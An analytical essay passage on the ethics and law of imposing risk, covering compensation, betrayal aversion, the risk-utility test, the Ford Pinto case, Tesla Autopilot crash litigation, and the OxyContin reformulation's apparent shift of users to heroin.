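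Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, defends rules stricter than cost-benefit analysis would require. He argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, because injury takes away people's ability to run their own lives, and he finds this priority in many American safety and environmental standards. His argument is a good reason not to trade pedestrians' lives for faster journeys. But it is a much weaker objection to Goodall's example, because the 1,000 occupants also avoid being killed.

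A veto is easier to defend if it requires the maker to fix the problem than if it bans the product indefinitely. If a software update would protect most of the 100 pedestrians within a few months, insisting on the update would lead to few extra deaths. A veto is also easier to defend if it is reserved for lasting groups of people who face a clear increase in risk. If no fix exists, the number of lives at stake has to count, as Frick admitted about the mine. An unavoidable danger to ten people could hardly justify giving up a system that saves 10,000 a year.

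### Whether compensation meets the objection

If some people have to bear a risk for others, those who benefit could at least pay them. Endörfer discusses the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who thinks even someone like Jeb could accept air travel if airlines took due care and compensated anyone they injured. Another philosopher, Yunmeng Cai, adds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk.

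Cai's principle is very close to the foreseeable-misuse standard. It allows a bystander to object to a car that lacks safeguard A, however many lives the car saves, because adding the safeguard would remove most of the danger and keep nearly all the benefit. On this view, compensation is for the harm that remains after the maker has taken reasonable precautions, and paying victims does not excuse a maker for omitting those precautions.

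The timing of the payment also matters. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for an injury like Jeb's. Airlines could pay that amount to each of the ten or so people who are hurt, or pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million at risk. Both schemes cost about $5 million and are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Endörfer argues that an *ex ante* contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, the theory would favour it, even though Jeb would receive only a dollar for losing an arm.

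Endörfer calls this result callous. One reply is that everyone has a separate duty to help a badly injured neighbour. But if that duty is only to drive Jeb to hospital, he is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it requires neighbours to replace the $500,000, it satisfies an *ex post* contractualist too, and Frick's approach loses the advantage of permitting more useful activities. Another reply is that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would change their minds, but anyone injured would still get nothing afterwards.

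His argument is a good reason to compensate the people who are actually hurt, as accident law generally does. It also makes the *ex post* view less extreme than its critics suggest, because Jeb no longer has a decisive objection to air travel if the airlines will restore him to roughly his former position.

Money cannot fully compensate someone who has died. Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition, under which compensation is full only if it leaves a person no worse off than before. A payment to a dead pedestrian's family may be just and badly needed, but it does nothing for the pedestrian. American regulators value a prevented death at $12 million or more, but they base that figure on what people will pay to reduce small risks, and few of those people would agree to die for that amount. Compensation therefore largely meets the objection for damaged property and many injuries, but for deaths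 it only makes the result less unfair.

### Betrayal aversion

Koopman and Widen often appeal to what the public would accept. People do seem to judge some deaths more harshly than others. In 2003, the psychologists Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published five studies of *betrayal aversion*, their term for a strong dislike of being harmed by something that is supposed to protect you.

In some of the studies, participants judged harmful acts and wanted heavier punishment for the same harm when the person or product responsible had a duty to protect the victim. In others, participants chose between two safety devices. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* describes the best-known choice, between identical cars with different air bags. With one air bag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% risk of dying from the crash. With the other, that risk was 1%, but the air bag itself had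 an additional 0.01% risk of killing the driver.

In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second. Most participants chose the first, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts the share at more than two thirds. Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with smoke alarms and vaccines. When they replaced the extra 0.01% risk with an equal risk that did not come from the device, most people chose the safer option, so the participants had not simply misunderstood the numbers.

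Sunstein considered betrayal aversion a moral rule of thumb that usually works but misleads people here. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, agreed that people use such rules but defended this reaction. Their defense has some merit, because a protector who does harm also destroys trust, and people who punish betrayal severely give their protectors a reason to be careful. But an air bag cannot be disloyal, and the participants were accepting 99 extra deaths to avoid one death of a kind they disliked.

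The preference also changes easily. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five more studies in which it became weaker. More people chose the safer device when its harm came from failing to act, when positive imagery was added, or when the risks were shown visually. People also chose it more often for someone else than for themselves. If a picture can change the choice while every probability stays the same, the original choice is poor evidence of what people would want on reflection.

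Even a stable preference would not settle what is right, because a majority can prefer something unfair to other people. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the moral problem, which is exposing some people to risk in order to protect others. Each participant chose for one person, who would both bear the risk and get the protection. The maker of a driver-assistance system decides for pedestrians, who may get no protection. A driver may refuse a safer air bag out of fear of betrayal, but that does not entitle a regulator to deny it to everyone else.

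Makers still have to plan for how drivers react to news of crashes. A driver who has read about a car steering into a barrier may switch the system off for good, and it would then no longer protect the driver or anyone outside the car.

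## Comparing the design with a safer alternative

Often a modest change to a product's design would protect nearly everyone, both the many people it saves and the few it hurts, so nobody has to choose between them. American courts look for such a change when someone claims that a design is defective, mainly by using the *risk-utility test*. Under this test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative.

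### The Hand formula

The test grew out of an older rule about carelessness. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sank. The man in charge of her had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He wrote that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break loose, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of the precaution. An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

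B < P × L

Tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, so an accident was fairly likely, and keeping a man aboard during working hours would have cost little. Judge Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible.

The formula assumes that the precaution removes the danger. Most precautions only reduce it, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. B has to include more than money, because a precaution can also make a product less useful or create a new danger.

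### One change at a time

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, applied similar reasoning to products in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm is, what the alternative would cost, and how it would affect the product's usefulness. Prescription drugs have a separate rule. A narrow exception covers products so dangerous and so useless that nobody should sell them in any form, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children.

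The injured person normally has to prove that a safer design was available. One woman blamed her crash on a Tesla's touchscreen, but she called no expert and offered no evidence that a safer design was feasible, so the judge ruled for Tesla without a trial (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In a 1997 article, the legal scholar David Owen criticised courts for describing the test as weighing all of a product's risks against all of its benefits. He argued for *micro-balancing*, which compares the costs and benefits of the specific safety feature the maker left out. A car takes people to work whether or not its fuel tank has a shield, so the usefulness of cars doesn't justify leaving the shield out.

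Micro-balancing is easy to apply to the invented driver-assistance system, which prevents 300 deaths a year but causes 50 through inattention. Suppose a million cars have the system and each prevented death is worth $12.5 million. Either safeguard costs $50 per car, or $5 a year over ten years. Safeguard A prevents 40 deaths a year, which lowers each car's yearly probability of causing a death by 40 in a million, a benefit of $500 per car a year. But it also leads some drivers to switch the system off, which causes 20 deaths a year, a loss of $250 per car.

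The maker could also add a camera to a car that already has safeguard A. The camera costs $400, or $40 a year. It prevents two of the remaining ten deaths from inattention and doesn't lead anyone to switch the system off.

| Change | Harm avoided per car each year | Burden per car each year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguard A | $500 | $5 in parts and $250 in lost protection | Yes |
| Add safeguard B | $500 | $5 in parts and $750 in lost protection | No |
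| Add a camera to safeguard A | $25 | $40 in parts | No |

Only the benefit that a safeguard would remove counts against adding it, so the table omits the value of the 250 lives that the system saves each year without one, which is $3,125 per car. A maker can therefore prove that its product saves thousands of people and still lose a lawsuit over a missing safeguard. The total benefit matters only if the safeguard would make the maker withdraw the product or make many people stop using it.

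The Restatement's commentary confirms the result for safeguard B, since it treats an alternative as inadequate if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but introduced other dangers that are as great or greater. In American courts, then, the duty to guard against foreseeable misuse does not usually extend to safeguards that would cause more deaths than they prevent. This removes most of the theoretical conflict between that duty and counting totals.

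The camera would save two lives a year, so someone who wanted the least possible harm would insist on it. But under the risk-utility test, the maker may leave it out because it costs $20 million for each life saved.

### What ordinary buyers expect

The older *consumer-expectations test*, which goes back to the previous Restatement of 1965, does not require an alternative design. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for simple failures, such as an exploding lemonade bottle, that people can recognize as defects without an engineer's explanation.

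The consumer-expectations test works less well when people have no definite expectations. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, a mother left her Model X parked with the doors open and the key inside, and her two-year-old climbed in and drove it into her. According to the California Court of Appeal (2026), she relied only on this test and gave up any claim based on risks and benefits. She lost because she had not shown that the design fell below the minimum safety that ordinary consumers take for granted, according to Axelrad (2026), a lawyer who summarised the ruling. She might have done better by proposing a specific change that would stop a toddler from starting the car, though she would then have had to defend its cost and inconvenience.

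The test is also hard to apply to bystanders, who have no particular expectations of a stranger's car. If the test is taken literally, a product that makes people safer could fail it. Air bags save far more people than they kill, but they could fail because drivers do not expect an air bag to kill them.

The main advantage of the consumer expectations test is that it holds companies to the impression their advertising creates. If a company calls its product "Autopilot", buyers may reasonably expect more of it than if it were called "steering assist". Florida allows injured people to use either this test or the risk-utility test, and in 2015 its Supreme Court refused to make them prove in every case that a safer alternative design existed.

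### The Ford Pinto and the price of a life

The risk-utility test gives companies a reason to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A company that puts this comparison in writing may regret it, as Ford did with the Pinto, a small car it sold in the 1970s.

In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. At the trial, jurors heard that changes costing $15.30 would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. In 1978 they awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

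The public mostly remembers the Pinto case for a Ford memo that the journalist Mark Dowie published in *Mother Jones* in 1977. The memo compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of preventing the resulting fires. Ford counted 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, totaling $49.5 million. Fixing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137.5 million. Many readers concluded that Ford had let Pinto drivers die or suffer burns to save $11 a car.

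The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected much of this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA, which was considering a federal rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo covered all the cars and light trucks sold in America in a year, not just Pintos, and did not concern rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 per death came from NHTSA. The judge did not let the Grimshaw jury see the memo. Dowie had blamed the Pinto for at least 500 deaths, but NHTSA knew of 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires.

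Schwartz did not conclude that Ford was blameless. Other trial evidence indicated that Ford had considered safer fuel tanks and rejected them partly because of cost. But companies have to weigh cost against safety in every design, and the risk-utility test requires it.

The memo's result also depended heavily on the value it gave to a life. At $12.5 million each, the 180 deaths alone would come to $2.25 billion. The repairs would cost about $1 billion in today's money, so on these figures the formula would now require them.

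The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors treat such calculations in an experiment published in 2000. He asked nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service to judge a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives at stake. Participants tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had made this comparison. They also tended to award more when the company had used a higher value for a life, probably because the larger number gave them a higher starting point for the award.

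The participants read a short description and didn't hear lawyers' arguments or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. Their anger is understandable, since a company that has calculated how many people will die cannot claim it didn't expect the deaths. But a company that avoids the calculation puts the same people at risk and is less likely to notice a cheap safeguard. It makes more sense to punish a company for using dishonest figures or for rejecting a safeguard that was clearly worth its cost.

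### The Autopilot investigations

American safety agencies had criticised Autopilot's design long before a jury did. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The NTSB, which cannot order recalls, recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver. Tesla did not respond, and it says that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

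In August 2021 NHTSA, which can order recalls, began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. It had analysed 467 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. In more than half of the frontal crashes with detailed enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react.

NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's "weak usage controls and high control authority". Autopilot was easy to switch on and steered well enough to win drivers' confidence, but did too little to keep them watching the road. This finding about foreseeable misuse does not depend on whether Autopilot reduces crashes overall, which Tesla's published crash rates cannot show.

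In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. It updated the software to make warnings more prominent, add checks when drivers used Autopilot away from highways, and temporarily suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla still did not *geofence* the system, which would have meant using the car's location to stop drivers from switching it on where it was not designed to work.

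NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or drivers disengaging Autopilot by accident. The count alone is weak evidence that the remedy failed, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash and nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This objection is stronger, because the drivers who most needed the remedy could avoid it.

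### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, along Card Sound Road with Autopilot on. The road is a mostly unlit, two-lane country road where pedestrians often walk and drivers stop on the roadside. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Pressing the accelerator stopped the cruise control from braking, while some of Autopilot's other functions stayed on.

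McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet.

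The car's log contained evidence against both McGee and Tesla. Autopilot gave drivers audible warnings if it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and after several warnings it switched itself off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He had learned that he could restore Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. He had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another.

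Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Tesla's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, she found enough evidence for the jury to consider the design under both of Florida's tests for a design defect.

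### The alternatives to Tesla's design

The plaintiffs proposed several changes to the car, some much more convincing than others. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge and technology available when the maker built the product, so each change had to be possible in 2019.

Geofencing was clearly feasible, since General Motors already used it to limit its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Tesla told owners in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The car had even detected that he was not on a highway, as shown by the lower speed limit it applied. The main burden of geofencing would have been that owners could not use the feature on other roads. Tesla could not easily argue that this was a great loss, because it had already told them not to use it there.

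Tesla answered that under guidance from SAE International, an engineering standards body, the driver decides when to use such a system. It also had a good argument that geofencing might not have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had missed the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs replied that without automatic steering McGee would have had to keep his hands on the wheel and would probably have paid more attention. This is plausible, but nobody can be sure.

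The proposal for a longer lockout fits the facts better. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, argued that each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. That would have burdened only drivers who kept ignoring warnings, and Tesla could have done it in software. Since McGee had already had a strikeout on that trip, Autopilot would have been off when he reached the junction. Tesla objected that he might have driven differently under a stricter rule and had his strikeouts at other times. But if he had driven more attentively to avoid a lockout, the safeguard would still have worked. However, Moore's evidence that lockouts change behaviour was weak, because it came from informal conversations with Tesla owners.

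The plaintiffs also wanted a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road, instead of a sensor that only measured force on the wheel. Super Cruise had such a camera. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that neither cameras nor geofencing were industry custom in 2019. Custom is some evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In a 1932 case, Hand held tug owners liable for the loss of coal barges that sank in a gale while under tow, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

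Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane was the weakest proposal. Tesla said that no car on sale could have stopped in those circumstances, and Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. Such a system might also have caused crashes by braking for nonexistent hazards. The case for a warning was stronger. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but made no sound, and Moore testified that a warning at that moment would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down. False alarms are annoying, but they are much less dangerous than unnecessary braking.

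The consumer-expectations test was harder to apply. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he also testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla had aired a commercial that said the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". McGee said that Elon Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy, though he had probably watched Tesla videos, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The ordinary buyer therefore probably did not believe this, but when a company sells hundreds of thousands of cars, even 7% of drivers being mistaken is a large and foreseeable danger.

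### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports total compensation of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of its share of the compensation, about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

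Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that evidence about Musk's statements and other accidents had prejudiced the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Jenkins, 2026, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*).

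Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its supporters' best argument is about incentives. The Chamber points out that the plaintiffs said this car needed geofencing and driver monitoring because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, even if that car would have been less safe. The Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax" and warns that companies will keep life-saving features off the market.

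The plaintiffs can reasonably answer that a car without automatic steering doesn't need a safeguard against drivers who trust automatic steering too much, just as a hand saw doesn't need a circular saw's guard. They were comparing Autopilot with a better-controlled Autopilot, which would have kept the benefits on highways. Tesla could also have reduced its liability by adding a lockout, without abandoning the technology.

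Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that seat belts or air bags might also make drivers less careful, so makers of any safety feature could face the same claim. Under the risk-utility test, though, such a claim would succeed only if the plaintiff could identify a reasonable safeguard the maker left out, and nobody has proposed a lockout for seat belts. The foundation also cites figures that associate driver-assistance systems with fewer crashes. That category usually includes emergency braking, so the figures do not show that automatic steering saves lives.

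The innovation argument is stronger when it is about unpredictable verdicts. A company may leave out a feature that would pass a fair risk-utility test if it fears that a jury, judging with hindsight, will award hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation quotes Viscusi's view that product liability "often serves as a barrier to innovations that would reduce accidents". Tesla takes in more than $90 billion a year and can survive a $243 million verdict, but a small company could not.

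This is a better reason to limit punitive damages than to excuse a defective design. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before a court can award them. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom said that case was different because it was decided at an earlier stage, but the foundation says the plaintiff there had already finished collecting evidence.

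The plaintiffs can answer that Tesla's log had recorded McGee's misuse 23 times and the company had done nothing effective about it, while its chief executive was telling the public that human supervision would soon make driving less safe. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* adds that Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations over crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. This is a good reason to distrust Tesla, but withholding data after a crash is separate misconduct from selling a dangerous design.

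The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom compared the $200 million with the full $129 million in compensation, which puts the punitive award well below the cap. Tesla's supporters, including the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, want the court to use only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for $1 million in damages. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation, but under Bloom's method it could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in this case.

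| If the appeals court | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Applies the cap to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Allows one dollar for each dollar of compensation | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Rejects punitive damages entirely | None | $42.6 million |

Even with the last of these outcomes, the finding that the design was defective would stand. Tesla would owe nothing only if it also won on liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

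Tesla has continued to settle other cases. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that in September 2026 the company settled, on confidential terms, a lawsuit over Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a Californian freeway. His family said Tesla's advertising had led him to believe the car would drive itself, while Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and cleared the case for trial.

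Fortune (2025) reports that jury trials against Tesla are rare because courts often dismiss crash lawsuits or the company settles them. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they leave other carmakers without a ruling on which safeguards the law requires. Geofencing would not have helped Mendoza Martinez, because he was on the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot. His case might have shown whether a carmaker must do more to keep drivers attentive even on roads where the system is meant to be used.

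## Checking what a safeguard does to the total

A safeguard can make a product safer and still cause deaths, because people who can no longer misuse it may switch to a more dangerous one. Those deaths are then attributed to the other product, so the company that added the safeguard may believe it worked. The best evidence comes from prescription painkillers. In 2010 a manufacturer replaced a widely misused pill throughout the United States within a few days, and economists have since tried to estimate how many deaths this prevented and how many it caused.

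### How liability law treats drugs

American courts usually judge the design of a prescription drug more leniently than the design of a car. This leniency comes from comment k, a note in the 1965 Restatement about "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes did serious harm but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Some courts protect every prescription drug this way, while others decide drug by drug.

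The Restatement (Third) of 1998 is even more lenient. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A manufacturer can win by identifying one group that the drug helps. Few courts have adopted this rule. Nebraska's Supreme Court rejected it in a 2000 case about an acne drug, partly because it would protect a cosmetic drug as fully as a life-saving one.

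The original OxyContin would have passed easily, since it gave patients who swallowed it whole up to 12 hours of pain relief. Under section 6(c), it would not have mattered that a harder-to-crush pill could have helped them just as much. The rule makes sense when doctors control who takes a drug, but it works badly for drugs that people steal, share or sell, because a doctor's careful prescription doesn't protect a teenager who finds the pills in a relative's bathroom.

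Section 6(c) therefore matches neither the net-harm standard nor the foreseeable-misuse standard. A drug can pass even if it does more harm than good overall and its maker ignored an obvious way to prevent misuse. Manufacturers also need FDA approval to change a drug's formula, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court relied on this requirement to block design claims against makers of generic drugs. In practice, the FDA influences a pill's design much more than juries do.

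### How the FDA came to count people who are not patients

The FDA traditionally asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks for patients who took it as directed. Under that approach, the death of someone who bought the drug on the street had little bearing on whether it should be on sale.

Opioids changed this. In 2013 the FDA refused to allow generic copies of the original OxyContin because of the risk of misuse. It later asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how to regulate opioids. In 2017 they recommended that the FDA consider the effects of its decisions on patients' families and communities, and on the illegal drug market. In draft guidance in June 2019, the FDA said it would weigh the risks of misuse, addiction and overdose to patients and to other people.

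This is close to the net-harm standard, because every death counts whether or not a doctor prescribed the drug. It also means a patient in severe pain could lose a useful drug because strangers misuse it. A safer pill seems to avoid that conflict, which helps explain why the FDA encouraged companies to develop "abuse-deterrent" opioids. The agency warns that people can still misuse opioids with that label.

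### The new OxyContin pill

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that a pill contained 10 to 80 milligrams of the opioid oxycodone, while Percocet, an ordinary painkiller with the same ingredient, contained 2.5 to 10. OxyContin contained more because it released the drug over 12 hours, so misusers who crushed a pill got a large dose at once.

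OxyContin's slow release had itself looked like a safeguard. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2017) note in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that FDA officials first expected it to make the drug less attractive to misusers, and that the original label wrongly described OxyContin as less prone to abuse than other oxycodone products. Purdue used this claim in its marketing. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction.

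In April 2010 the FDA approved a new version of Purdue's OxyContin pill that turned gummy when crushed, making it much harder to snort or inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and began shipping only the new one on 9 August, at the same price and without a public announcement. Purdue also had a commercial reason for the change, since its patent on the old pill was about to expire, and the FDA later refused to allow cheaper generic copies of that pill.

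The new pill reduced misuse of OxyContin. In a national survey, the share of people who reported misusing it fell by more than 20% between 2010 and 2012, and some medical studies found a drop of about 40% among recreational users. Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, found that misuse fell steeply at first but then levelled off. Some people learned to defeat the new design, and it didn't prevent anyone from swallowing too many pills. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, which covers a Canadian debate over making such pills compulsory, points out that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting drugs meant to be swallowed.

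### Whether heroin deaths replaced opioid deaths

Cicero and Ellis asked people in treatment how they had responded to the new pill. About a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or nearly a quarter of the whole group, had switched to heroin. But the survey was small, and people in treatment are not typical of everyone who misuses painkillers.

Evans and his co-authors looked for the month in which heroin deaths began to rise. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the deaths before it and another to the deaths after it, then picked the month at which the trend changed most sharply. That month was September 2010, just after Purdue switched pills in August. Prescriptions and shipments of oxycodone stopped rising at almost the same time. None of the seven other opioids the authorities tracked showed a similar downturn, so a general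 crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both had been high, fast enough to double the earlier death rate in about a year and a half.

Evans and colleagues concluded that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but the evidence for an exact exchange is weaker than this suggests. Nationally, they found no statistically clear change in the trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths, though they could have missed a modest saving or loss of lives. After the change, combined deaths grew more slowly in three of the four groups of states and slightly faster in the fourth, where both heroin and oxycodone had been common. The pill may therefore have saved lives where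 heroin was hard to find.

In the published version of their article, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) instead tested whether heroin deaths rose more in states where many people had misused OxyContin, since the new pill should have mattered most there. Before 2010, heroin death rates were similar in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards they rose fastest where misuse had been highest. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which suggests that something specific to OxyContin was responsible.

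In Alpert and colleagues' 2017 draft, each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the estimate implies about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois. Deaths from oxycodone and similar opioids fell by 2.4 per 100,000 for each percentage point, though this figure was only marginally significant. The estimates imply that the reformulation may explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths up to 2013, and that total overdose deaths did not fall.

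The harm appears to have grown with time. Powell and Pacula (2021) extended the same comparison to 2017. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, also rose faster in the states with more OxyContin misuse. Deaths involving cocaine, which dealers may have mixed with fentanyl, later followed the same pattern. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill sent customers to illegal dealers, who met the extra demand with a cheaper and deadlier drug. They estimate that the change raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 figure amounts to about 38,000 deaths, more than half of all American overdose deaths that year.

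### Reasons to doubt the largest estimates

Powell and Pacula reached the figure of 11.6 by estimating what would have happened in a country where nobody had misused OxyContin. Every state had some misuse, and they warn that they may have extrapolated too far. Their method also implies that overdose deaths would have gradually fallen after 2010 without the new pill, which is possible but optimistic.

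Geography may explain part of the result. Heroin in the eastern states was usually a white powder, which is easy to mix with fentanyl, while much of the heroin in the west was a sticky tar. Several states with high OxyContin misuse, such as Rhode Island and West Virginia, are in the east. Powell and Pacula checked whether differences in population, age, ethnicity and immigration could explain their result, but not whether differences in the type of heroin could.

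It is also hard to tell what would have happened if Purdue had kept selling the old OxyContin pill, which might have addicted many more people. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* that misuse of OxyContin was still growing in most of the country before the reformulation, so comparing states with more and less misuse cannot easily answer this.

Wolff, Dowd and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin on prescription pain*, dispute the link to heroin more directly. Four of the nine authors worked for the FDA. The study used a national survey of 81,400 adults who had misused painkillers before the change, and compared the 17,000 who had misused OxyContin with those who had misused only other painkillers. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, it found that the OxyContin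 group's odds of starting heroin were 58% lower than expected from the other group's experience, but found no significant effect on overall heroin use.

The unadjusted percentages make this result look less reassuring.

| In the past year | OxyContin group, before | OxyContin group, after | Other painkillers, before | Other painkillers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused painkillers | 55.8% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 23.8% |
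| Started using heroin | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Used heroin | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Had a heroin use disorder | 3.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The odds of starting heroin look so favourable mainly because the other group's very low rate roughly doubled. Heroin use grew by similar proportions in both groups, but the OxyContin group gained 18 users per 1,000 people and the other group only two. Deaths depend on the number of users, so the survey is compatible with a large rise in deaths among people who had misused OxyContin. It does not prove that the new pill caused the rise, because cheaper heroin would also have affected that group most. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that the survey omits homeless people and people in institutions, many of whom are at high risk.

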